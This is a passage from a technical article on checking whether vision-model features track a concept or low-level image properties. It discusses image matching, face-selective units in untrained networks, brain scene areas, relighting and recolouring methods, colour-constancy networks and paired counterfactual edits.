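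Matching also removes information that belongs to the concept, such as the whiteness of snow. A response that persists after matching is therefore easier to interpret than one that disappears. If the response falls, the researcher can check whether the model still classifies the altered pictures correctly. The researcher can also give a snow picture the histogram or amplitudes of a different snow picture. If the response falls about as much as it did after the original matching, distortion of the picture probably caused the drop.

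### Choosing images that already match

Researchers can instead leave the pictures unaltered and select groups that already have similar statistics. The earlier example had 900 bright and 100 dark photographs of snow, and 200 bright and 800 dark photographs without it. A researcher could keep 200 bright and 100 dark photographs from each group. The feature would then average 0.63 on the snow and 0.43 on the rest, which gives the correct snow effect of 0.20 without regression. However, only 600 of the 2,000 photographs would remain, and they may be unusual, because dark photographs of snow may mostly show dusk or deep shade.

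Shir, Abudarham and Mudrik (2021), in *You won't believe what this guy is doing with the potato*, present 120 pairs of photographs showing the same person performing an action with either a suitable object or an absurd one, such as taking a picture with a camera or a porcupine. They used SHINE to compare luminance and contrast between the two versions. They also compared the outputs of the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier whose early filters respond to simple edges and colours. This extra check is sensible because it can detect differences that the researchers had not thought of. They offer a subset of 100 pairs in which they found no low-level differences. But failing to find a difference does not prove that two groups are equal, especially if the groups are small, so it helps to report how large the remaining difference is.

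### Face-selective units in untrained networks

A dispute about faces shows how much images can still differ after careful matching. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights, so it couldn't have learned what a face is, and looked for units that responded more to faces than to anything else.

The test images were greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, with 200 per category used to find face-selective units. The pictures were controlled for luminance, contrast, and object size and position, and the objects were placed on scrambled backgrounds. Pictures within a category were also about as similar to one another as to pictures from other categories. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other category (p < 0.001). Across 100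 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this criterion.

They did not correct the threshold for the number of units, but chance alone can't explain this result. Even if faces were compared with only one other category, only about 22 units with no preference should appear to favour faces by chance at this threshold. The face pictures must have differed from the others in some way that random filters could pick up.

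The overall layout of light and dark is a more likely explanation than local detail, because the units responded less to scrambled faces and to distorted faces that kept the original texture. Most faces have two dark eyes above a dark mouth, and equating luminance and contrast does not remove that pattern. When Baek and colleagues searched for the images that best activated these units, they found blurred, face-like patterns. The units also responded less to upside-down faces. In a separate test on 1,000 categories of photographs, Baek and colleagues found selective units for only 39 categories, mostly objects with a simple outline.

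*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, supports this explanation. It used computer models of furniture and other household objects. The objects and their backgrounds had the same distribution of pixel values, with a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation of 51, so on average the objects were no brighter than the background. The 20 random networks still contained an average of 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. One toilet unit still responded more strongly to toilets when they were turned by 45 degrees, but not when they were turned by 90 degrees. It is much more likely that some units in a random network happen to respond to the outline of a toilet than that the network has a concept of toilets.

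Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, reached a different conclusion about untrained networks. They tested 20 networks, made from four designs with five sets of random weights each. Their pictures came from the same matched collection that Baek and colleagues used, with 288 each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, and 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as selective for a category if its response to that category exceeded its response to every other category with t > 7, where t is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. No untrained network had selective units for all three of faces, bodies and scenes, and several had no selective units at all.

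The two results conflict less than they seem to. With 288 pictures per category, t = 7 requires the averages to be at least 0.58 standard deviations apart. Baek and colleagues' criterion, with 200 pictures per category, requires a gap of only about a third of a standard deviation. Random networks could easily contain hundreds of units with a weak preference for faces and almost none with a strong one.

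The more important disagreement is about whether the units' preferences hold for new images. Dipani and Ratan Murty lowered their threshold to t = 3 and tested the resulting units on a separate published collection with 80 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes and objects. The preferences did not consistently hold for these pictures, although they did in the 35 trained models.

Baek and colleagues also tested their units on new faces, including photographs from two other sources and computer-generated faces. The units responded more to all of them than to non-faces. But the researchers describe only the faces as new, and a unit that prefers a certain layout may respond just as strongly to new objects that share it. In a further test, they used held-back pictures of both faces and other objects and trained a simple classifier to detect faces from the units' activations. The classifier performed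 well, but these pictures came from the same collection as those used to find the units.

Matching removes only the differences that the researcher thought of. A search through tens of thousands of units will pick out those that respond to the remaining differences, as the search for number-selective units did. Held-out pictures from the same collection can show that a unit's preference was not due to chance, but they share the collection's style, backgrounds and typical poses. Testing whether a feature tracks the concept requires new pictures from another source, both with and without the concept.

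Matching test images for luminance and contrast is still not enough to establish a label. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that face-selective units in the trained models distinguished human from animal faces more sharply than the face area of the human brain does. Body-selective units depended heavily on whether the limbs were visible, possibly because they were responding to exposed skin. Using different pictures to find the selective units also produced very different sets of units.

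### The scene area in the brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they label a brain region. The parahippocampal place area responds more to pictures of scenes, such as streets and rooms, than to faces or single objects. Scenes tend to have more fine detail and more right angles than faces do, so the area might be responding to those.

Rajimehr, Devaney and colleagues (2011), in *The "Parahippocampal Place Area" Responds Preferentially to High Spatial Frequencies*, found by accident in brain scans that the parahippocampal place area responded more to a computer-drawn cube than to a sphere with the same surface and lighting, although neither is a scene. They then filtered photographs to keep only coarse, medium or fine detail. Fine detail meant patterns with more than five stripes per degree of the visual field, where a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees. Face photographs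 filtered to keep only fine detail produced almost twice the response of normal faces, and about as much as pictures of places.

Contrast does not explain this result. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the normal faces had a contrast of 0.21 and the fine-detail faces had only 0.05. If the area simply responded more to higher contrast, the normal faces should have produced the stronger response.

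The preference also appeared in ordinary, unfiltered scenes. Rajimehr and colleagues ranked 1,148 photographs by their share of fine detail and drew eight at random from the 50 highest and eight from the 50 lowest. The area responded more to the detailed scenes. This is good evidence that fine detail affects the area's response even when every picture is a scene. However, eight pictures per group is few, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

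None of this shows that the area responds only to fine detail. Rajimehr and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether detail or scenes mattered more, because detail and "placeness" have no common scale.

Shahin Nasr and colleagues later proposed that the area prefers right angles. In reply, Bryan, Julian and Epstein (2016) ran three experiments, reported in *Rectilinear Edge Selectivity Is Insufficient to Explain the Category Selectivity*, and used SHINE to match the images' mean luminance and contrast in each. The first confirmed that the area responded more to arrays of squares than to arrays of circles.

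The second experiment used 52 faces and 52 scenes with many right angles, and 52 of each with few, selected from 377 faces and 543 scenes. The area still responded much more to scenes than to faces. Right angles had no overall effect, and the response was weaker to scenes with many right angles than to scenes with few. Among pictures with many right angles, faces and scenes still differed by about 0.3 standard deviations on the right-angle measure, but this was small compared with the gap of almost four standard deviations between pictures with many right angles and pictures with few.

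More seriously, the early visual cortex, which responds to simple properties such as edges and contrast, also responded more to the scenes. The two groups of pictures must therefore have differed in some other low-level property, despite the matching. Measuring an early stage of processing is a useful check for such differences, and researchers can do this in a network by measuring its first layers.

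The third experiment used pictures rebuilt from small squares, which added right angles, or small circles, which removed them. The faces had slightly more right angles than the scenes, so an area that preferred right angles should have responded more to faces. The area still responded more to scenes, and the early visual cortex no longer showed a significant difference. Reversing a confound can be more convincing than equating it, because an imperfect match could leave a small difference that produces the expected result.

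Bryan and colleagues make a strong case that right angles alone do not explain the response to scenes. However, their measure could miss right angles that look slanted from the camera's position, and they used only natural outdoor scenes. They also did not match their images for fine detail, so their result does not directly answer Rajimehr and colleagues.

### Animals and tools

He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, varied the concept and the amount of detail independently, but used animals and tools instead of scenes. Animals tend to be rounded and tools elongated, so they chose equal numbers of round and elongated examples of each. For instance, they matched a turtle with a steering wheel. They filtered some pictures to leave only coarse detail and others to leave only fine detail.

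They compared the pictures with a measure that includes layout, which SHINE does not equate. It applies 32 filters, one for each combination of eight orientations and four levels of detail, and averages the strength of each filter's output in every cell of a 4 × 4 grid, giving 512 numbers per picture. Animals and tools of the same shape differed from each other about as much as animals differed among themselves. Round and elongated things differed clearly, so the measure could detect a difference in shape.

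The team used separate pictures to find six brain regions that preferred animals or tools. They then scanned 20 people as they viewed the matched pictures, and all six regions kept their preference. Detail and shape also affected some of the regions, but activity patterns in five of the six revealed the category more accurately than they revealed detail or shape. A second group of 20 people gave similar results.

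This is better evidence for a category label than equal brightness and contrast would be, because the match also covers the rough position of edges and texture. But a grid of 16 cells is coarse enough that eyes, fur or a handle could easily fit inside one cell. The brain may also use knowledge about animals that doesn't come from the picture, and He et al. think this knowledge contributes to the response.

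### Faces in objects

People often see faces in objects such as peppers and coffee cups, an effect called pareidolia. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) asked whether image networks treat these objects as faces. They used 32 photographs of real faces, 32 of objects that seem to have a face, and 32 of similar objects without one. The photographs were not matched for luminance or contrast.

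They trained five networks of the same design on different combinations of face and object tasks. For every pair of pictures, they measured how much the activations in each layer differed. They compared these differences with two idealised patterns, one in which the face-like objects group with real faces and one in which they group with ordinary objects. They used partial correlation to measure how well each pattern fitted after accounting for the other.

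In the network trained to recognise both individual faces and kinds of objects, the correlation reached 0.25 for the face pattern and 0.36 for the object pattern. Face-like objects were thus somewhat similar to real faces but more similar to other objects.

Gupta and Dobs then matched the Fourier amplitudes and histograms of all 96 pictures with SHINE_color and repeated the analysis. The object pattern remained in all five networks, but the face pattern weakened substantially. They concluded that low-level properties played a crucial role in making the face-like objects resemble faces.

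General damage to the pictures probably doesn't explain the result alone, because it should have weakened both patterns. But the object pattern also depends on separating real faces from everything else, which may be easy enough to survive considerable distortion. The matching may also have removed part of the resemblance itself, since dark spots positioned like eyes and a mouth contribute to a picture's Fourier amplitudes.

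The team matched amplitudes and histograms together in one pass, so the result does not show which of the two mattered. They also worked in HSV, which leaves hue unchanged and does not fully equate luminance. Repeating the analysis with only amplitudes matched, with only histograms matched, and in greyscale would show how much each property contributed.

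## Changing the light or the surface colour separately

Matching removes a difference in brightness whatever its cause. But luminance is reflectance times illumination, so a snow scene can be bright because snow is white or because the sun is strong, and a feature may track either the reflectance or the illumination. An experimenter can separate these causes by relighting the scene without changing its surfaces, or by recolouring a surface without changing the illumination.

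### What each kind of feature should do

Suppose a mug comes in a white glaze that reflects 90% of the light and a grey glaze that reflects 30%. The lamp above it can deliver 100 or 300 units of light. The mug then reflects these amounts:

| | Lamp at 100 | Lamp at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| White mug | 90 | 270 |
| Grey mug | 30 | 90 |

A feature that follows luminance will give the same activation for the white mug under the weak lamp and the grey mug under the strong lamp, because both reflect 90 units. A feature that follows illumination will change with the lamp but not with the glaze, and a surface-colour feature will do the reverse. A feature that tracks mugs of any colour will give about the same activation in all four pictures, but so will a feature that doesn't respond to mugs. The researcher therefore also needs pictures of the same table without the mug.

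With more than two lamps and glazes, a regression can summarise the results. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log L = log R + log E, where L is luminance, R reflectance and E illumination. The researcher can then fit

a = β₀ + β_R · log R + β_E · log E + error

to the activations a and compare the two slopes:

| What the feature follows | Slope for the surface, β_R | Slope for the light, β_E |
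|---|---|---|
| Luminance | not zero | equal to β_R |
| Illumination | zero | not zero |
| Surface colour | not zero | zero |
| The object, whatever its colour | zero | zero |

Real features may well fall between these patterns. A feature with slopes of 2 for the surface and 0.5 for the light would track surface colour and correct for most, but not all, of the change in light.

Some concepts include a surface colour. Snow painted brown is arguably no longer snow, so a weaker response after recolouring doesn't count against the label "snow". A large change in the response after relighting does count against it, as long as the snow is still clearly visible. The camera's exposure has to stay fixed, because automatic exposure would cancel much of the change in brightness.

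### Brightening the file instead

The simplest substitute for relighting is to brighten or darken the image file. A global gain multiplies every linearised pixel value by the same number. A gamma change raises every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the same power. Both change brightness without reproducing the effects of a new lamp.

For example, a lamp on the left delivers 100 units of light to the left half of a white wall and 20 units to the right half, which is in shadow. The wall has a reflectance of 0.9, so the halves reflect 90 and 18 units. A gain of 2 turns these into 180 and 36, so the left half is still five times as bright and the shadow stays on the right. Moving the lamp to the other side would give 18 and 90. No gain or gamma can produce this, because both leave the brighter pixel brighter. They also can't move the highlight on a glossy mug, because the highlight's position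 depends on where the lamp is.

A gamma change also mixes a change of light with a change of surface. Under the same light, a surface with a reflectance of 0.8 has twice the luminance of one with a reflectance of 0.4, however strong the light is. Squaring the linear values raises that ratio to 4, as if someone had repainted the darker surface.

A global gain is still a good test for brightness alone. If a feature's activation holds steady when the same photograph gets much darker, the feature doesn't follow brightness, though it could still follow strong sunlight.

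### Photographs and renderings under several lights

The most trustworthy way to relight a scene is to photograph it again under another lamp. The Multi-Illumination dataset (Lukas Murmann and colleagues, 2019) has 25 photographs of each of 1,015 indoor scenes. A motor turned a flash to a new direction for every photograph, as Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shedding Light*. Each scene contains a grey ball and a chrome ball, which record the light that reached them.

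The objects in a scene stay the same across its 25 photographs, so any change in a feature's activation must come from the light, apart from camera noise and small movements. A researcher can compare this variation with the variation between scenes. If the activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 within scenes and the scene averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, the light accounts for 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.8²), or about 1.5%, of the variance. But none of the photographs is lit mainly from directly behind or from below, so the test could miss a feature that responds to backlighting.

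Wang, Kaya and colleagues (2026) photographed 30 outdoor scenes for *WildRelight*, each from a fixed position under five to seven natural lighting conditions between late morning and sunset. They saved unprocessed camera files, in which pixel values are proportional to the light the sensor collected. Exposures were typically 1/500 of a second in the afternoon and 1/100 in the evening, so a researcher has to divide by the exposure time before comparing brightness. Leaves and clouds moved between photographs, so the team marked these areas by hand for others to exclude. A feature for an uncommon object may not be active in any of the 30 scenes.

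Computer rendering removes this limit because the researcher can place any object under any lamp and knows every reflectance exactly. VIDIT, one of the collections that Farinha and Clark (2026) used to train the relighting model in *PIXLRelight*, has 300 virtual scenes, each under 40 lights that combine five colour temperatures with eight directions. Rendered objects may look unlike the photographs a vision model learned from, so it is best to check first that the feature is active on the rendered object.

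### Relighting models

If a researcher has only one photograph, a generative model can estimate how it would look in another light. Many of these models rely on the equation

I = A · S + R,

applied at every pixel of the image I. A is the albedo, an estimate of the surface's reflectance. S is the shading, which describes the light that arrives there, and R is a remainder for highlights, transparency and similar effects. Relighting means keeping A and replacing S and R.

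Farinha and Clark compared six models on 30 indoor scenes from the Multi-Illumination dataset. They scored the models by peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference from the real photograph, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Higher scores are better. The last column converts each score into a typical error per pixel.

| Model | Information about the new light | Score (dB) | Typical error, share of full scale |
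|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionRenderer | map of the surrounding light | 15.02 | 18% |
| RGB↔X | shading | 16.20 | 15% |
| UniRelight | map of the surrounding light | 16.71 | 15% |
| V-RGBX | shading | 17.79 | 13% |
| Ouroboros | shading | 19.38 | 11% |
| PIXLRelight | albedo, shading and remainder | 29.18 | 3% |

PIXLRelight's lead is large, but the comparison favours it. It had trained on other scenes from the same dataset, while the other models ran as released. It also received all three maps computed from the target photograph, and these maps contain most of what the photograph shows. In ordinary use, a person places virtual lamps in a rough 3D reconstruction of the scene, and there is no real photograph to measure the error against. The model also led by 8 to 9 dB on six further scenes under everyday lighting, but it again received maps from the target.

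These scores also omit errors in overall brightness, which matter most for a test of brightness. Farinha and Clark rescaled each colour channel of every output to fit the target photograph before scoring it. This sensibly ignores differences in exposure, but it hides errors in the overall brightness and colour of the light. Wang and colleagues also rescaled the overall intensity. Anyone who uses such a model to test a feature therefore has to measure the brightness of its outputs.

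Outdoors, Wang and colleagues measured 22.81 dB for DiffusionRenderer, a typical error of about 7%, and 15.87 dB for RGB↔X. DiffusionRenderer probably did better than it had indoors because it received a measured map of the surrounding light instead of an estimated one. Such maps also treat all light as coming from far away, which is more accurate for sunlight than for a desk lamp. Further training on 22 of the outdoor scenes raised DiffusionRenderer's score on five others from 23.28 to 25.95 dB.

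The kind of error matters as well as its size. In Farinha and Clark's examples, UniRelight left out the highlight from a desk lamp and the shadow behind a backpack. If the shadows don't change, a feature that tracks them won't change either, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it ignores the light. V-RGBX kept a strong magenta tint from one original photograph and washed out the colours of others. Such errors can make a surface-colour feature seem to respond to light.

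General image editors can also relight a picture from a written instruction. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) tested six of them on turning on a lamp and found that the leading ones predicted well how its light would spread. But its scoring accepted any lamp brightness, lamp colour and overall exposure, so an edited picture may look right even though the researcher has no control over how much the light changed.

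These editors also alter parts of the picture that should hardly change. *Per-Light Reshading Learned from Single Images* (2026) tested Qwen-Image-Edit on 128 pairs of photographs that differed only in their lighting. The model scored 16.93 dB in the quarter of each picture that needed the most change, a typical error of 14%. It scored 24.23 dB in the other three quarters, still an error of about 6%.

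Giroux and colleagues measured how well 16 image generators and editors infer the direction of light. They covered the two balls in photographs from the Multi-Illumination dataset with flat grey circles and told each model to paint in matt grey spheres. They then compared the shading on a painted sphere with that on the real one. The median error in direction ranged from 11° for FLUX.1 Fill to 35° for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and newer models were no more accurate than older ones. When the three worst models were excluded, the median error was about 12° for light from the front and 42° for light from above and behind. An instruction such as "lit from behind" may well produce light more frontal than the researcher intended, although relighting a scene is a different task from painting a sphere.

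Relighting each photograph with its own original lighting is a useful control. The output should equal the input, so any change in the feature's activation shows how much the relighting model disturbs the feature when the light stays the same. PIXLRelight is likely to do well on this control because it adjusts the original image instead of generating a new one. It predicts a gain g and an offset b for each pixel and applies them to the original image I as (1 + g) · I + b, which keeps most of the fine texture.

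### Recolouring

Most recolouring operations need only arithmetic on the pixels:

| Operation | Calculation | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | set all three linear colour channels to the pixel's luminance | luminance of every pixel | hue and saturation |
| Hue rotation | in CIELab, keep the lightness L* and turn the colour coordinates (a*, b*) by an angle | luminance of every pixel | hue |
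| Lightness change | multiply the linear values inside the object's outline by one number | the object's hue, and the ratio of its lit and shaded parts | the object's luminance |
| Contrast reversal | replace each luminance L with 2m − L, where m is the image's mean | mean, standard deviation and strength of every striped pattern | which areas are light and which are dark |

Converting an image to greyscale tests whether a feature needs colour. If the feature still responds, neither hue nor saturation can explain the response, though brightness still can. Hue rotation keeps the image colourful, so it is a fairer test for models trained on few grey photographs. As with matching, CIELab suits this better than HSV, but some of the rotated colours are too saturated for a screen to display, and clipping them changes the luminance slightly.

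Changing an object's lightness uses the same arithmetic as a global gain, but only on the pixels inside the object's outline. This imitates a darker or lighter surface, whereas changing the whole picture imitates a different exposure. Researchers have used similar luminance shifts on faces.

Contrast reversal suits features that may depend on a layout of light and dark, such as the face-selective units that Baek and colleagues found in untrained networks. Reversing a greyscale face around its mean brightness turns the dark eyes light but leaves the mean, the contrast and the Fourier amplitudes unchanged. Pixels more than twice as bright as the mean would become negative, so the researcher may have to lower the contrast of both versions first. A weaker response is hard to interpret because no real light makes shadows brighter than their surroundings. If the response persists, it can't depend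 on dark eyes in a light face.

For an object with shadows across it, painting a flat new colour over the surface would remove the shading. *Olbedo* (2026), which recolours roofs in aerial photographs, avoids this by estimating the albedo R at each pixel and dividing the image by it to get the shading. Multiplying that shading by a new albedo R′ gives the recoloured image,

I′ = R′ · I / R.

A white wall reflects 90 units in the light and 18 in the shade. Dividing by its correct albedo of 0.9 gives shading values of 100 and 20. Repainting the wall to an albedo of 0.3 under the same shading gives 30 and 6, so the lit part is still five times as bright as the shaded part and the shadow is as deep as before. *Olbedo* reports that general image editors often changed the lighting or washed out details when they performed the same task.

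The method depends on the estimated albedo excluding the effects of lighting. If the model treats the shadow as dark paint, it might estimate an albedo of 0.9 on the left and 0.18 on the right. The estimated shading would then be 100 everywhere, and the repainted wall would reflect 30 units everywhere. The recolouring would have removed the shadow, changing the apparent illumination as well as the surface colour. *Per-Light Reshading Learned from Single Images* shows one failure in which the model included the colour of a green light in the surface colours, so adjusting the lamps could not remove the green.

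*Albedo Drift* (2026) measured how much error increases when a scene is relit using an albedo estimated under a different light. For rendered rooms, the median error rose by less than 2%, far below the predicted 15–60%. For objects in an MIT collection, the main models' error rose by 5–21%. A researcher can run the same check by estimating a scene's albedo under two lights and comparing the results.

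Even perfect recolouring of a surface slightly changes the light around it. When *LiveRelight* (2026) turned one kitchen wall red in a 3D scene and kept the lamps fixed, the ceiling and neighbouring surfaces also took on a red tint, because light bounced off the wall onto them. Changing only the wall's pixels leaves out this effect, which is usually small. But a feature for "ceiling" may respond to a red wall only because the ceiling has picked up the tint.

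### The colour selectivity index

Recolouring thousands of images for every neuron takes time, and a quick index can show which neurons are worth testing. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, began by collecting up to 100 image patches that activated a neuron most, all with at least 70% of its maximum activation. They averaged these patches, giving more weight to those with higher activation. The colours of the average patch form a cloud of points in a space with one axis for intensity and two for colour. If v is the direction in which the cloud spreads most and b is the intensity axis, the index is

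α = (1/90) · arccos(b · v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖)),

with the angle in degrees. An index of 0 means that the average patch varies only from dark to light, and an index of 1 means that it varies only in colour.

In VGG-M, a network for recognising objects, about 40% of the neurons in the first layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. The network's overall performance also relied on colour. Turning the test images grey raised its error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%, although some of the increase may have come from the unfamiliar look of grey images.

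The index describes the images that activate a neuron most strongly, but it doesn't show whether the neuron depends on their colour. A ladybird neuron would score high because ladybirds are red, even if it responded just as strongly to grey ones. A neuron that responded to any vivid colour would score low, because red, green and blue patches average out to grey. A low score also can't distinguish a neuron that tracks brightness from one that tracks shape. The index can therefore help choose candidates, but recolouring the images is still necessary to find out whether colour matters.

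### Networks trained under one light or many

A feature can follow surface colour under changing light only if the network has colour constancy. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) tested what a network needs in order to learn colour constancy.

They rendered a simple room with a lamp in the ceiling, six coloured patches on the back wall and one floating object. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 surface reflectances, measured from the paint chips of the Munsell colour system. The light came from 279 natural illuminations (278 in the abstract). The images recorded how strongly the light would excite each of the three types of cone cell in the human eye, instead of red, green and blue values. The network had to identify which paint chip the object's reflectance came from.

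One group of networks learned from about 400,000 images under 251 of these lights, and the team kept the other 28 for checking. A second group learned from the same number of images under a single standard daylight, D65. Each group had ten copies of a small network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The task was hard under varying light because the lights typically shifted a colour by more than the distance between neighbouring chips, so a network that did not correct for the light would often choose the wrong chip.

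On new shapes, the varying-light networks identified the right chip in 76% of images under lights they had not seen before, and the fixed-light networks did so in 86% of images under their usual light. The team then tested both groups on 330 of the chips under four new lights, tinted yellow, blue, green and red. The varying-light networks still did well, but the fixed-light networks almost never chose the right chip.

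To measure constancy, the team compared the network's error with the shift that the light had caused:

CCI = 1 − |C_N − C_M| / |C_M,D65 − C_M|.

Here C_M is the colour of the correct chip under the test light, C_N is the colour that the network's chosen chip would have under the same light, and C_M,D65 is the correct chip's colour under D65. If the light shifts a colour by 10 units and the network's choice is 2 units off, the index is 0.8. The index is 1 for a correct answer and close to 0 if the network does not correct for the light. A negative index means the error is larger than the shift.

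The varying-light networks scored above 0.83 on three quarters of the images, which is near the top of the range for people. The fixed-light networks mostly had negative scores, so they did worse than a device that measures colour perfectly but never corrects for the light. Their failure shows that unfamiliar light can disrupt a network, so a feature may change under an unusual lamp even if it doesn't follow luminance.

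The average index for the varying-light networks also depended on the colour of the light, and was 0.86 under yellow light and 0.64 under red. Natural daylight varies mainly between yellow and blue, so training had included lights similar to the yellow and blue test lights, but none like the red and green ones. All four test lights had the same total power, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would handle a large change in intensity.

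The same idea gives an index for a single feature. Suppose a feature's activation is 2 for the grey mug under the weak lamp, 3.5 for the grey mug under the strong lamp and 8 for the white mug under the weak lamp. The grey mug under the strong lamp has the same luminance as the white mug under the weak one, so a luminance feature would have risen from 2 to 8 when the grey mug was moved to the strong lamp. This feature rose by only 1.5, so its index is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. The index is meaningless if the feature hardly distinguishes the two mugs under the same lamp, because the denominator is then close to zero.

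### What the networks used to correct for the light

Flachot and colleagues then changed the scene around the object to find out how the networks recognised the light. They removed the six patches, replaced them with patches that looked as they would under D65, or pasted the object, still lit by its tinted light, into a room under D65. The table gives median results for their small network and for ResNet-50, a much larger standard network that they trained on the same images.

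| Scene | Small network, correct chip | Small network, constancy index | ResNet-50, correct chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Patches removed | 40% | 0.6 | 95% |
| Patches from the wrong light | 25% | 0.23 | 87.5% |
| Whole room under the wrong light | 0% | −0.46 | 0% |

The small network used the patches, especially the red and yellow ones, along with other cues. Without the patches, accuracy fell by about 20% in one of its ten copies and 60% in another. ResNet-50 and three other designs hardly needed the patches. But every network failed when cues throughout the room matched the wrong light. The small network's median error in that test was 11.4 units, almost the same as the 11.3 of the fixed-light networks, so it had apparently treated the tint of the light as part of the surface colour.

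Researchers often isolate an object by pasting it onto a plain or unrelated background. This result suggests that a feature that follows surface colour in complete scenes may then change with the light, because the network can no longer estimate the light from the surroundings. Relighting tests should therefore change the light across the whole scene, including the object.

The varying-light networks also did better than standard colour-correction formulas. One formula assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey and treats any tint in the average as the colour of the light. It had a median error of 4.6 units and an index of 0.48. Dividing every pixel by the true colour of the light still left a median error of 2.9 units and gave an index of 0.65, because light bouncing between surfaces makes the illumination vary from place to place. The small network's median error was zero, so it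 must have corrected for more than one overall tint.

The team trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to identify the chip, and the constancy index rose steadily from the first layer to the last. A conclusion about a feature in one layer therefore can't be assumed to hold in the next.

To see how the network represented colour, they measured how similarly each layer responded to the two chips in every pair, and reduced the result to a three-dimensional map. They then compared this map with the Munsell system, which orders colours by hue, lightness and saturation as people see them. The match rose from 63% of the variance in the first layer to 91% in the first fully connected layer. The raw cone signals gave 66%, so the first layer did not improve the match. The later rise came from learning, since the match fell from layer to layer in copies of the network with random weights.

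The training had treated all wrong chips as equally wrong, so the network didn't have to place similar colours close together. The larger networks named the chips more accurately but kept similar colours less close together, and their best match in any layer was 53%. A network can therefore recognise surface colour very well without separate features for hue and lightness. As with number, it may represent surface colour only in a combination of features.

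Recordings from monkeys show a similar difference between single units and groups. Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, showed monkeys natural-looking textures and scrambled versions at seven levels of contrast. At single recording sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, both texture and contrast affected the response, and a low-contrast natural texture could produce less activity than a high-contrast scrambled one. The team then combined 32 sites in a weighted sum, with weights orthogonal to those that best predicted contrast. This sum distinguished natural from scrambled textures at almost any combination of contrasts, because the sites differed in how much they responded to each property.

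### Comparison with human observers

People also use their surroundings to correct for the light. In *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026) asked whether a network that estimates the surface colour at every pixel of an image depends on the same clues. The human data came from an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which ten people explored an office and ten others explored a landscape.

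Each person memorised a grey toy lizard under neutral light. The light then turned red, green, blue or yellow, or stayed neutral, and the person had a minute to adapt before choosing the same lizard from five. One had the original surface. Another reflected the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light, so a person who didn't correct for the new light would choose it. Two had surface colours between these, and one had a colour beyond the original. The team placed each person's preferred match on this scale, with 0% for no constancy and 100% for perfect constancy.

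They tested the network on images of the same lizards. They used its estimate of each lizard's surface colour to find the lizard it would match to grey, then disturbed one clue at a time. The table gives the resulting change in the constancy score, in percentage points.

| Change to the scene | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf under the lizard keeps its colour whatever the light | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
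| Bright white object keeps its colour whatever the light | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Added objects shift the scene's average colour against the light | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 |
| Recoloured surfaces shift the scene's average colour against the light | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 |

The changes that most reduced the network's constancy were similar to those that most reduced people's. On a scale where 1 is the level of agreement between people, the network's agreement with people was 0.76, while the best of six other methods reached about 0.57. The network had some advantage in this comparison because the team had trained its final layers on the undisturbed versions of these two scenes. That training makes its high constancy in those versions unsurprising, so the drops in constancy when the scenes were disturbed are more informative.

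The network differed most from people when the team added objects, especially outdoors. The team notes that the network's colour estimates for the five lizards were sometimes so close together that tiny differences changed the score a lot. In a second experiment with four leaf colours, people's colour constancy fell mainly when the light's colour was opposite to the leaf's. The network showed this pattern outdoors but hardly at all indoors.

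Recolouring most of the scene to offset the tint of the light caused the largest drop in colour constancy. The picture's average colour then gave little information about the lamp, and both people and the network lost most of their constancy. A researcher who recolours and relights the same picture should therefore recolour only the object. Otherwise a feature that normally follows surface colour could fail the test because the picture no longer contains enough information about the light.

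## Editing the concept while holding the lighting fixed

Instead of relighting the snow, a researcher can add, remove or replace it while leaving everything else, including the light, unchanged. The researcher then compares the feature's activation on the original picture and on the altered copy, called a counterfactual edit. This is the most direct test of a concept label, but only if the edit changes nothing except the concept, and removing snow from a photograph usually also makes the photograph darker.

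### The paired design

Each picture serves as its own control. If aᵢ is the activation on picture i and aᵢ′ the activation on its edited copy, the effect of the edit is the average change,

d̄ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ),

with a standard error of s_d/√n, where s_d is the standard deviation of the n changes. Suppose a feature's activation varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 3, while removing the snow lowers it by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 pairs the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2. Comparing 25 snow photographs with 25 unrelated photographs would give a standard error of 3 × √(2/25), or about 0.85, because the differences between scenes would no longer cancel.

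Removing the concept from a picture shows whether the activation depended on it there. Adding the concept to a scene without it shows whether it can raise the activation, and can also produce pictures that collections lack, such as snow at dusk. Replacing snow with white sand removes the concept but keeps most of the brightness.

In many models, the activations for one image patch also depend on the rest of the picture, so it helps to record the change in activation both inside and outside the edited region.

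### How the pairs are made, and how they leak

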